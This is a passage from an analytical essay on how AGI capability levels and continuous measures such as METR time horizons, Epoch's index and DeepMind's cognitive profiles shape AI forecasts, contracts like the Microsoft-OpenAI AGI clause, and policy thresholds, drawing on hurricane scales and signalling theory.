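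The same experts gave a median date of 2030 for a horizon of eight hours at 80 percent reliability, which fits badly with their forecast for the end of the year. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling time of about seven months, while going from 3.4 to eight hours by 2030 implies a doubling time of roughly three years. Medians from two questions needn't describe any single person's view, and some experts may have expected progress to slow. But readers can see the mismatch only because both questions used the same underlying measure. They can't tell from the experts' date for AGI whether it assumes an equally sharp slowdown.

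This wave can't show whether people revise AGI dates more slowly than time-horizon forecasts when AI improves, because the report gives no earlier AGI date from the same panel. The report compares only one question with an earlier round, and that question used a different set of levels, Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

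Over nine months, experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, a fifth of a level. In the same forecasts, the share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38 to 53 percent. The shift in opinion looks substantial when measured by the most likely level but slight when measured by the average, because many experts had been close to the boundary between two levels.

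### How far a definition moves the date

Two forecasters can agree completely about the pace of AI and still give different dates because they set the cut point for AGI in different places. If one requires a time horizon *r* times as long as the other does, and horizons double every *D* months, their dates differ by *D* × log₂(*r*) months, by the same formula as the waits between levels:

| Ratio between the cut points | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
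|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 100 | 24 months | 47 months |

A tenfold disagreement about what AGI requires changes the forecast date by about 12 months at the current pace of progress and 23 months at the pace METR found for 2019 to 2025. Faster progress therefore makes definitions matter less, at least in calendar time.

Differences of this kind can't explain a gap as large as the 69 years between the dates for tasks and occupations. At a doubling time of seven months, 69 years is 118 doublings, and no reading of the two definitions puts them that far apart. Respondents who gave the later date must either have doubted that any such trend would lead to AI that could do the last occupations, or not have been thinking about a trend.

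A forecaster often has to guess which value of the measure corresponds to the named milestone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In that April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the trend was faster. But he had also reduced the horizon that the milestone seemed to require, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one, after seeing how well Claude Opus 4.6 performed.

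With Kokotajlo's new estimate of a four-month doubling time, a threefold reduction brings the date forward by 4 × log₂ 3, or a little over six months, which is about a third of the whole revision. (Their model lets growth accelerate, so its own split would differ.) The reduction came from changing a guess about how to translate the milestone into hours, and the milestone's definition stayed the same, so this wasn't goalpost-moving.

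By August the group was less confident in matching a time horizon to the Automated Coder milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, which is closer to what the milestone describes.

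Shane Legg's forecasts for "Minimal AGI" show the same problem. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 Legg put the chance of reaching that level before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent. In September he had given a 50 percent chance by 2028. A real advantage of naming a level and keeping to it is that the two forecasts look comparable, and they suggest that Legg has become more confident.

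But the November forecast came about 13 months before its deadline. At the current pace, moving the threshold for Minimal AGI tenfold in either direction would shift the date by 12 months. Someone with a somewhat looser definition could share all of Legg's beliefs about progress and think Minimal AGI is nearly here, while someone with a stricter one could expect it at the end of 2028.

The forecast also leaves out how much AI will have improved by then. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow from 27 hours to about two working months over those 13 months. That is a large change to plan for, whether or not it counts as Minimal AGI.

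### Forecasts that someone can score

People usually defend cut points by saying that nobody can score a forecast without them. Lee (2026) argues against vague levels in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article whose title asks whether anyone will be able to score the prediction "AGI 2027". The prediction comes from the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The report grades its own predictions every year, and it judged that two of the previous year's ten had come true, five had partly come true and three had failed. Under its rules, a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them. But "AGI 2027" has no definition, so there are no conditions to check.

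Checking forecasts against outcomes can correct a whole field. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too slow, as were Todd's own. Those who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and only slightly.

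If ambitious scenarios and talk of AGI had anchored forecasts to the next big level, the forecasts in this record should have overestimated the pace of progress, but most underestimated it. Named levels may still have raised the forecasts. If so, something else lowered them by more, and removing the levels would have made them less accurate.

The defence is a better argument for precise questions than for levels. A forecaster can state a median and a range for METR's time horizon at the end of 2027, and anyone can score that against the published figure without a cut point. Cut points are more useful when people care about an event that either happens or doesn't. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, on the panel's ninth wave, includes a question about when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model.

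Named scenarios also work well as conditions in forecasting questions. Karger and colleagues asked economists what economic growth they expected overall and what they would expect if AI progress were rapid. The median forecasts for the late 2020s were 2.5 percent a year overall and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. By asking both questions, the researchers found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of what very capable AI would do to it, and less from different views of how soon such AI would arrive. A single question about growth would not have separated these two sources of disagreement.

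For forecasts of capability, the simplest improvement is to ask about several cut points on one measure. A survey might ask for the chance that the longest time horizon METR has reported by the end of 2027 exceeds each of these values:

| Time horizon | Chance of exceeding it (invented answers) |
|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 95% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 80% |
| 400 hours | 45% |
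| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 10% |

A reader who thinks AGI requires a working month of independent work can read off 80 percent, and one who thinks it requires a working year can read off 10 percent, so they can use the same forecast without agreeing on a definition. The answers also have to fall as the cut points rise, which makes careless responses easy to spot. Where only a panel can judge the outcome, titotal suggests asking separately how likely each scenario is, which scenario the panel will choose most often, and how many panelists would recognise rapid progress if it happened. The institute could score answers to the last two questions, while the first would record what the expert believes.

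Several cut points would still divide the possibilities into ranges, so partition dependence could return. Researchers can measure it by giving half of the respondents two extra cut points between 400 and 2,000 hours. The extra cut points provide no information about AI, so the chance of exceeding 400 hours should stay at 45 percent. With a pull of *λ* = 0.3, it would rise to about 50 percent, because four of the seven ranges would lie above 400 hours, compared with two of the original five. The researchers could estimate *λ* from the size of the rise and use it to correct the other answers.

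## What levels offer policymakers and the public

A forecaster can give a probability for every value of a measure, but an official eventually has to choose an action, such as approving a model's release or delaying it. Levels may help by giving people a shared vocabulary, being few enough to remember, and marking a point at which many parties can agree to act.

DeepMind says its levels are meant partly to provide a shared vocabulary, which is most useful to people who don't work on AI. A minister, a union leader and a hospital manager can discuss what should happen once AI does most office tasks as well as the median professional. To discuss a 50 percent time horizon of 27 hours, they would first have to learn whose working time the hours measure and which tasks METR used. The advantage disappears if they attach different meanings to the same label, as people do with "AGI".

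Most schemes also have about as many levels as people can handle. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments in which people tried to identify tones played one at a time. They could reliably tell apart only about six, however many tones the experimenters used. Remembering levels is different from identifying tones, but a scale with 40 levels would probably be no easier to use than a plain number.

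Plain numbers can mislead people even when they measure something familiar. *Wind Speed Perception and Risk* reports that people on average perceive a 60 mph wind as a 75 mph one, and that they become more accurate with each tropical storm they experience. Someone who makes this mistake will read a forecast of 75 mph winds and imagine winds that are really 60 mph. Because the force of wind rises with the square of its speed, the storm will push about 56 percent harder than they expect. Hardly anyone has as much experience with AI time horizons as with wind.

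### When a level is all a decision needs

For a yes/no decision, a level can be as useful as the full measurement. Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator can order a security review that costs $1 million and prevents an expected $25,000 of damage for each hour of a model's time horizon. The review is worth its cost if the horizon is at least 40 hours. If a level begins at 40 hours, a regulator who knows only whether a model has reached it will make the same decisions as one who knows the horizon to the minute.

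If the level begins anywhere else, a regulator who relies on it will make the wrong decision about every model between its cut point and 40 hours. With models spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the losses are:

| Level begins at | Mistake | Average loss per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | reviewing models with horizons of 8 to 40 hours | $0.5 million |
| 40 hours | none | none |
| 167 hours | not reviewing models with horizons of 40 to 167 hours | $1.2 million |

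More generally, let *B*(*x*) be the net benefit of acting when the underlying measure is *x*, and *a* the value at which acting starts to be worthwhile. Let *c* be the level's cut point and *f*(*x*) the density of systems at *x*. Then

expected loss = ∫ |*B*(*x*)| *f*(*x*) d*x*, taken over the values between *a* and *c*.

Close to *a*, acting and not acting are almost equally good, so a slightly misplaced cut point does very little harm. If *B* rises in a straight line and systems are evenly spread, a cut point twice as far from *a* does four times as much harm.

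For the same reason, small measurement errors near a well-placed cut point do little harm. They may affect which company gets the headline, but a regulator who fails to review a 41-hour model loses only $25,000. Large errors still matter. If a model's true horizon is 80 hours and testers measure 35, a plausible error for time horizons, the missed review costs $1 million.

Different people need different cut points. No single level can mark when to stop checking AI's work both for a company whose mistakes do little harm and for a hospital whose mistakes do a lot. Levels are also a poor guide to decisions about amounts. An official setting a budget for AI security should probably spend more on a 160-hour model than on a 41-hour one, even if both are at the same level.

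### Agreeing when to act

A cut point can be useful even if it isn't the best one for anyone. Suppose six companies have promised to adopt expensive safeguards once AI becomes dangerous enough, and each decides for itself when that is. If each independently has a 90 percent chance of concluding that the time has come, there is only a 53 percent chance that all six will. Any company that doesn't adopt the safeguards gains an advantage, which may lead the others to reconsider. If the companies agree beforehand on a level and on who tests for it, they will all get the same answer, as long as they accept the tester's verdict.

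A capability level can give people an agreed point at which to act even if AI systems don't change abruptly there, as long as people don't mistake it for a real change in the system. Speed limits work the same way. Driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 50 km/h, but a common limit lets drivers predict one another and gives the police a rule to enforce. Drivers who know that the limit is a convention aren't misled by it. Companies could also agree on a number instead of a named level.

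### What an interested company can credibly say

Outsiders often depend on a company's word about a model they can't test. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the general problem, in which a sender knows some quantity and a receiver has to act on the sender's report. If the sender's and receiver's interests differ somewhat, the sender will in effect report only which of several ranges the quantity lies in.

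In the standard example, the quantity, here the capability of a company's new model, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The public wants an accurate estimate, while the company wants the public's estimate to be too high by a fixed amount, the bias *b*. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the public's estimate and the estimate that side prefers.

Exact reports can't be credible here. With a bias of 1/20, a company whose model is at 0.50 would report 0.55. If the public learned to subtract 0.05, the company would report 0.60, and so on. Coarse reports can be credible because the company can't exaggerate slightly. It has to either tell the truth or exaggerate by a whole class, which is usually more than it wants to.

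For this to work, a company exactly at a cut point must be equally happy with the class above and the class below. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, show that each class must then be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 0.2 when the bias is 1/20. If there are three classes and the lowest has width *w*, then

*w* + (*w* + 0.2) + (*w* + 0.4) = 1,

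so *w* is about 0.13 and the cut points are at about 0.13 and 0.47. With four classes, the widths would add up to 4*w* + 1.2, and *w* would have to be negative. Three is therefore the maximum.

The second cut point, 0.467, is easy to check. The public's best estimate for each class is its midpoint, which is 0.30 for the middle class and 0.73 for the top one. A company at 0.467 wants the public to believe it is at 0.517, which is equally far from both estimates.

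The top class covers more than half of the scale, so a claim that a model is extremely capable is the least precise. Even so, the three classes keep 81 percent of the variance in capability, compared with 89 percent for three classes of equal width. A company that wanted to seem harmless, perhaps to avoid regulation, would have the opposite bias, and its widest class would be at the bottom.

A stronger bias allows fewer classes. The thresholds in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) imply that *N* classes are possible only if the bias is below 1/(2*N*(*N* − 1)). A company could credibly use five classes, the number on OpenAI's scale, only if its bias were less than a fortieth of the range. If its bias were a quarter of the range or more, its claims would carry no information.

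This result explains why vague claims may be the best that outsiders can get, but it doesn't support any particular published scheme. The credible cut points depend on the company's bias, and a published scheme is unlikely to use the same ones. If a scheme had five levels of equal width and the public took every claim at face value, a company with a bias of 1/20 would overclaim by one level whenever its model was in the top quarter of any level but the highest.

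The result also applies only to claims that nobody can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with an approach that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. If an independent tester certifies scores, the company with the best score has good reason to publish it. The public will then assume that the companies that didn't publish did worse, which gives the best of those a reason to publish too, and so on down to the worst. Checked scores can therefore be both exact and credible. But the argument assumes that the public knows a score exists, and a company can withhold the score of a model that outsiders have never heard of without raising suspicion.

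In experiments, senders also often reveal more than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note this pattern among people who play the game in a laboratory, and they found it again when they put eight language models in the sender's place. At a bias of 0.12, the models scored about 0.82 on a measure where 1 means full revelation, while the highest score the theory allows is 0.18. Most of the models stated the true value plus their bias, so anyone who knew the bias could work out the true value. A company that manages its publicity would presumably be less transparent.

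### Hurricane categories and what they leave out

Weather forecasters have used levels for decades, so researchers can study how the public responds to them. The Saffir-Simpson scale sorts hurricanes into five categories by wind speed alone, but wind causes only 8 percent of deaths in US hurricanes. Storm surge (seawater that the storm pushes ashore) causes 49 percent and rain 27 percent (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025, *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*). Hurricane Katrina, which killed more than 1,800 people in 2005, was a Category 3.

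Mol and colleagues compared this scale with a newer one that rates wind, surge and rain separately, then combines the ratings. They showed warnings about ten invented hurricanes to 4,000 people in US coastal states. Everyone saw the wind speed, the surge height and the inches of rain. Half also saw the usual wind category, and the other half saw a category for each hazard and an overall one. A storm with Category 3 winds, a small surge and 31 inches of rain was a Category 3 for the first group and a Category 5 for the second.

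| | Wind-only categories | Three-hazard categories |
|---|---|---|
| Storms whose main hazard people identified, out of 10 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Intention to evacuate (1 to 5), four storms that the wind scale underrates by two or more categories | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Intention to evacuate (1 to 5), two storms with the same category on both scales | 3.1 | 2.7 |

People who saw only wind categories did very badly on the first question, even though the information they needed was on the same screen, in feet and inches. Wind was the main hazard in two of the ten storms, so answering "wind" every time would have scored 2. The marking was strict because only one answer counted as correct, even when a storm had two equally serious hazards. When the researchers marked more generously, scores roughly doubled, and the three-hazard group still did better.

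Better understanding changed people's plans much less. Intentions to evacuate from the underrated storms rose by 0.2 points. Both groups planned to use sandbags in about 3.2 of those four storms on average, and the small difference between the groups didn't meet the researchers' standard of significance.

The drop for the two milder storms surprised the researchers. They suggest that an eight-foot surge sounds alarming until people learn the storm is only Category 2. If so, the labels either corrected an exaggerated fear or reassured people too much. The experiment can't show which, because nobody knows how many people should evacuate a hypothetical town. Mol and colleagues want more research on Category 3 storms in particular, since many people treat that category as the signal to evacuate.

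Hurricane Sally, a Category 2 storm that brought about 30 inches of rain, showed the danger of such a signal in 2020. In a survey that Mol and colleagues cite, several people said they usually leave only for Category 3 and above, and many said the rain surprised them. The category gave them a clear rule for acting together, but that rule didn't account for rain, the main hazard.

The experiment is only a partial test of whether people would do better with no levels at all, because everyone in it saw categories of some kind. One group saw surge and rain as numbers only, while the other saw the same numbers with levels attached, and the second group was much better at picking out the main danger. Levels seem to help people read several unfamiliar numbers at once, provided that each important quantity has its own level.

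A level may also be more useful with advice attached. Space City Weather, a forecasting site, describes a test of this in *We’re updating our flood scale. Here’s why*. It randomly assigned 100 adults from the Gulf Coast to see either its ordinary five-stage flood scale or a version with an action for each stage, such as fuelling vehicles at stage 3 and finding a safe evacuation route at stage 5. The site judged the experiment a success and is updating the scale. No general AI scheme gives the public such instructions, and it isn't obvious what they would be.

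How a scale combines separate ratings also matters. On the new hurricane scale, the overall category is never lower than the highest of the three hazard categories, so one extreme hazard is enough to make a storm a Category 5. Under DeepMind's "most tasks" rule, a model with one extreme ability and many mediocre ones gets a low rating. That makes sense for judging whether AI can replace an office worker, but not whether it is dangerous.

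### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI is the best-documented case of an AI level used as a trigger. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Anything OpenAI's board declared to be AGI was excluded from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms, according to CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained*.

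The charter's definition of AGI was too vague for this purpose. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a report that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft added a financial test. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This was easier to measure, but profits also depend on prices and competitors, so a price war could have delayed OpenAI from meeting the test even if its models were no less capable.

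The companies then changed the arrangement twice in six months:

| Period | Who decided that AGI had arrived | What depended on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Until October 2025 | OpenAI alone | Microsoft's rights to new technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, if an independent panel agreed | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of revenue, and its access to research methods |
| From 27 April 2026 | nobody | nothing in the published terms |

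Under the old terms, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Fortune (2025) reported that this worried Microsoft. A declaration from OpenAI would therefore have been weak evidence about the technology. The panel was meant to solve this by having outsiders check the claim.

The companies also limited how much depended on the panel. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI. In February 2026, the two companies said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged.

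Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the AGI trigger with dates. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would run until 2032 and no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took those words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

The companies said they wanted simplicity, flexibility and certainty. They did not say AGI was impossible to verify, and other parts of the bargain changed at the same time, so the case doesn't prove that the panel would have failed. There is no public sign that it ever had to rule on a claim. But the value of certainty is easy to estimate. If the companies had disagreed tenfold about the time horizon that AGI requires, their dates for AGI would have differed by one to two years, depending on the pace of progress. For every $1 billion a year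 in payments, $1 billion to $2 billion would have been in dispute.

A date suits a payment because both sides mainly need to know how much they will owe, but it would be a bad trigger for a safety rule. If a rule on dangerous models took effect in 2030, it would be three years late if such models arrived in 2027 and unnecessary for five years if they arrived in 2035. The contract is therefore better evidence against tying large sums to vague levels than against capability triggers in general.

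Removing the clause also made it less risky to talk about AGI. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), a Chinese commentary, points out that about four months after the contract changed, Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived. Under the earlier terms, Brockman's remark could have alarmed Microsoft's lawyers. By September, the remark had no contractual consequences, which is one reason to give it less weight.

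### Whether a common language stays neutral

The benefits described so far depend on a scheme merely describing AI systems. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) doubt that any scheme can do only that. They point out that the best standard for one of DeepMind's purposes, such as assessing risks, may not be the best for another, such as measuring progress. Anyone who designs a standard for risk must first decide which risks matter most, and people with different values will disagree about that.

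They find such choices throughout the DeepMind scheme. It leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, and so treats mental work as the kind that matters. Morris and colleagues also reject another proposed test, in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million, partly because it might encourage unsafe systems. This makes safety one of the scheme's aims, though they didn't list it at the start.

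Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the levels of driving automation, on which DeepMind modeled its own, as their main example of a description that became a goal. The engineers' society that publishes the driving levels presents them as a way to simplify communication. According to a 2021 critique by Debbie Hopkins and Tim Schwanen, the levels also promote a single, expert-led vision in which automated cars are the future of transport, and help remove obstacles for the industry. A scale that ends in full automation does make a level 2 car sound unfinished, even to people who would rather have more buses.

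It is harder to show that the levels caused any of this. Carmakers and software companies wanted to build self-driving cars anyway, and we can't tell from a critique of the scheme's wording how much less they would have built without it. Scales also don't always become goals. People don't want Category 5 hurricanes, for example. The risk seems greatest when powerful companies already want what the top level describes, as with AGI.

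Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also draw on research into commensuration, the practice of measuring different things by a common standard. Common standards help large institutions to coordinate and to automate their decisions, and weaker groups sometimes resist by arguing that certain things can't be measured. Over time, people organise their work around the standard and stop questioning it. This acceptance makes a level useful as a trigger, but it can be a problem for people who had no say in where the cut point was set.

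In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that policy should depend on three specific capabilities rather than on AGI levels: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Because AI's abilities are uneven, a system could threaten national security while unable to fold clothes or drive a car. A government that waited for AGI might therefore act too late.

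AISI found evidence for OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating of GPT-6 Astra, while Shane Legg doubted that the model was AGI by OpenAI's own definition. An official waiting for agreement about AGI would have had no reason to act on AISI's findings.

But this is an argument for improving levels rather than abandoning them. "Expert-level virology" is a cut point, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want developers to withhold a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once it could help create weapons of mass destruction. Like the three-hazard hurricane scale, their proposal would rate each danger separately, so the public would have to follow three ratings instead of one. It could also miss a danger that isn't on the list.

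### Levels in law

No legislature appears to have given DeepMind's or OpenAI's levels legal force. Where lawmakers have needed a threshold, they have tended to choose something easier to measure. When the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, a model was presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training had taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold sorts models into two levels. The amount of training computation is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, but a developer can work out in advance which side of the line a model will fall on.

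Aguilera Briones warns governments against simply adopting a company's definition of AGI. Whoever sets the definition determines when any rule that depends on it takes effect. He thinks a state needs the ability to contest, certify and revise such a threshold under public accountability, an ability he calls "definitional sovereignty".

Suppose a law required a licence for any system at Competent AGI or above, and used DeepMind's scheme to define that level. The scheme leaves open the tasks and the pass mark, so somebody would have to settle both before the law could apply. If legislators left that to DeepMind, an AI developer would be deciding which of its own and its competitors' products needed a licence.

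## Continuous measures as an alternative to levels

Legislators who didn't want to depend on a developer's levels could write a number into the law instead. The European Union did this with training computation, but researchers have since built several measures of what AI systems can do. These measures don't use DeepMind's cut points, though they can all mislead.

### Time horizons outside METR's tasks

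METR reports its results in hours of human work, which most people find easier to grasp than a test score. To get those hours, it has to time people doing the tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four software engineers typically attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29 percent of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

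Measuring AI progress by how long tasks take people makes sense only if longer tasks are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that this holds well for METR's software tasks as a whole. It held poorly when METR tried tasks about understanding videos, and in 2026 other researchers found a weak link across a broad range of economically relevant work.

When task length has little effect on a model's success rate, a small improvement can produce a very large and misleading jump in its time horizon, even without cut points. Suppose a model completes 55 percent of one-minute tasks and 45 percent of ten-hour tasks. METR's curve puts its horizon at about 24 minutes, halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale. If the next model does five percentage points better at every length, it completes half of the ten-hour tasks, so its horizon is ten hours, about 24 times as long.

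*BRIDGE* (2026) argues that extending time horizons to other kinds of work relies on increasingly fragile assumptions, and that nobody can run new human studies as fast as new benchmarks appear. It proposes estimating each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then converting that difficulty into human time. This is much cheaper, but the conversion still needs a link between difficulty and human time.

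The shape of the curve is also a choice. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, calls the curve "a convenient functional form". It compared METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *t* is the human time and *h* the horizon. Both curves give a 50 percent chance when *t* equals *h*, and they ranked the models in nearly the same order. They can disagree badly about long tasks. On a task ten times as long as the horizon, METR's curve with a slope of 1 gives a 9 percent chance of success, and exponential decay gives 0.1 percent. For a model with a 27-hour horizon, that is the difference between sometimes finishing a seven-week project and almost never finishing one.

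These objections apply more to the hours than to the trend. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability without converting it to human time, the rescaled results almost matched METR's chart. They were closer to it than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on software tasks, though with somewhat unreliable units.

### Epoch's capabilities index

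Epoch AI takes the opposite approach and gives up familiar units in order to use more tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. In simplified form, it assumes that

expected score on a benchmark = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. As the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out, not every model has to take every test. Two models can be compared even if they have no test in common, as long as other models connect their tests.

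Epoch AI's index is harder to outgrow than a single test because Epoch can add a harder benchmark when models reach the top of an existing one, while keeping the same scale. The index also shows changes of pace that a few levels would miss. Epoch found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In a separate analysis, Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four continuous measures, including the index and METR's time horizon. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because developers who train hard on coding and mathematics will raise scores on all three.

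The index's weakness is that a point has no meaning outside it. Only the difference between *C* and *D* matters, so Epoch could add 1,000 to every model and every benchmark without changing any predictions. A model at 150 is therefore not 10 percent more capable than one at 136. Equal gains in points aren't necessarily equal gains in ability either. If *a* is 1, a model that starts level with a benchmark and gains one unit of capability at a time will see its score rise from 50 percent to 73 percent and then to 88 percent. The two one-unit gains are equal only by assumption. Lewis compares such measures to a funhouse mirror because any of them might stretch or squash true capability.

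The index is at least fairly precise on its own terms. Epoch gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.06, with a 90 percent interval from 145.34 to 148.51. At 14 points a year, the interval covers less than three months of progress. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers about 13 months at the current doubling time. (That is a 95 percent interval, for a model near the limit of METR's test, so the comparison flatters Epoch.)

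### A percentage of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a score that looks much easier to understand. It divides intelligence into ten broad abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, long-term memory and speed, based on a theory psychologists use for human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that matches a well-educated adult in all ten scores 100 percent.

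A percentage can lead readers to add their own cut points. At 57 percent, GPT-5 seems to be just over halfway to AGI, although nothing in particular happens at 50. Readers may also extrapolate from the score as if every point were equally hard to gain. The score rose from 27 to 57 percent in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take another 42 months, and AGI would arrive in early 2029. But both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which is worth ten points, so the trend offers no evidence about when those points will come.

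Adding up the ability scores can also hide a crippling weakness. A system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for memory storage would score 90 percent but forget each day's work by the next morning. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this and publish the ten separate scores for that reason.

The score also hides progress beyond full marks in any one area. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that was far better at mathematics would gain no points for that. Full marks therefore act as a cut point, which readers can't see from the total.

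### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

DeepMind, which proposed the levels, has also proposed a way to measure AI systems without an overall score. Burnell and colleagues would test a system on ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The system's score for each faculty is the percentage of those adults it outperforms. A profile shows the ten scores separately, so a high score for memory can't offset a low one for reasoning.

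These percentages aren't comparable with the percentiles in DeepMind's levels, because the levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while the profiles compare it with adults in general. A system could write better than 90 percent of the adults in the sample but worse than most professional writers.

The main problem is that nobody can yet draw a profile of a real system. The three profiles in the paper describe invented systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are largely missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They want the tests to be secret and independently checked, which will make them expensive to build and replace.

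The profiles also cannot show further improvement once a system outperforms everyone in the sample. With a sample of 1,000 people, a system slightly better than the best of them gets the same percentage as one that is vastly better.

Burnell and colleagues reintroduce cut points when they explain how to read a profile. They describe a system that falls below the median in at least one faculty, one that beats the median in all ten, and one that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten. DeepMind's Competent and Exceptional levels also begin at the median and the 99th percentile. Requiring all ten makes the result very sensitive to measurement error. Suppose a system is truly at the 55th percentile in every faculty, which is 0.13 standard deviations above the median, and each measurement has an error of 0.1 standard deviations. The system has a 90 percent chance of scoring above the median in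 any one faculty but only a one in three chance of doing so in all ten, so testers would usually report a significant weakness that it didn't have.

### What people see in a graded chart

People can misread even a perfect measure. Fast growth is usually shown on a logarithmic chart, where equal distances represent equal multiples. In 2020, Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed about 2,000 Americans a chart of COVID-19 deaths, using a linear scale for half of them and a logarithmic scale for the other half. When asked to compare the number of deaths in two different weeks, 84 percent of the linear group answered correctly, but only 41 percent of the logarithmic group did. The two groups were about equally confident in their answers.

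People can mistake a steady epidemic for one that is dying out when they see total deaths on a logarithmic chart. If 10,000 people die every week, the total goes from 10,000 to 20,000 in the second week and from 100,000 to 110,000 in the eleventh, but the later rise is only a seventh as tall on the chart.

The logarithmic group's predictions were worse too. On average, they expected about 71,000 deaths by the following week, while the linear group expected 63,000 and the researchers' statistical forecast was 56,000. The evidence is less clear on whether such mistakes change which policies people support. Romano and colleagues found some differences in policy preferences, but in a Canadian experiment by Semra Sevi and colleagues, also from 2020, the scale didn't affect support for confinement.

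A linear chart of time horizons would instead make the first years of progress nearly invisible, much as they are inside DeepMind's Emerging level. If 27 hours were drawn 10 centimetres high, GPT-4's five minutes would be about a third of a millimetre high, and the one-hour horizon of March 2025 would be less than 4 millimetres. Newsroom America cites a remark in MIT Technology Review that people often misinterpreted METR's original chart because its measures were so complex.

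People also extrapolate exponential growth badly in any format. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue rapidly growing series, shown as numbers or as graphs. In a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, five further steps lead to about 22,000. It wasn't unusual for two thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of it improved their estimates. In 2020, however, Joris Lammers and colleagues managed to correct people's belief that coronavirus cases were growing by a constant amount, and support for social distancing rose.

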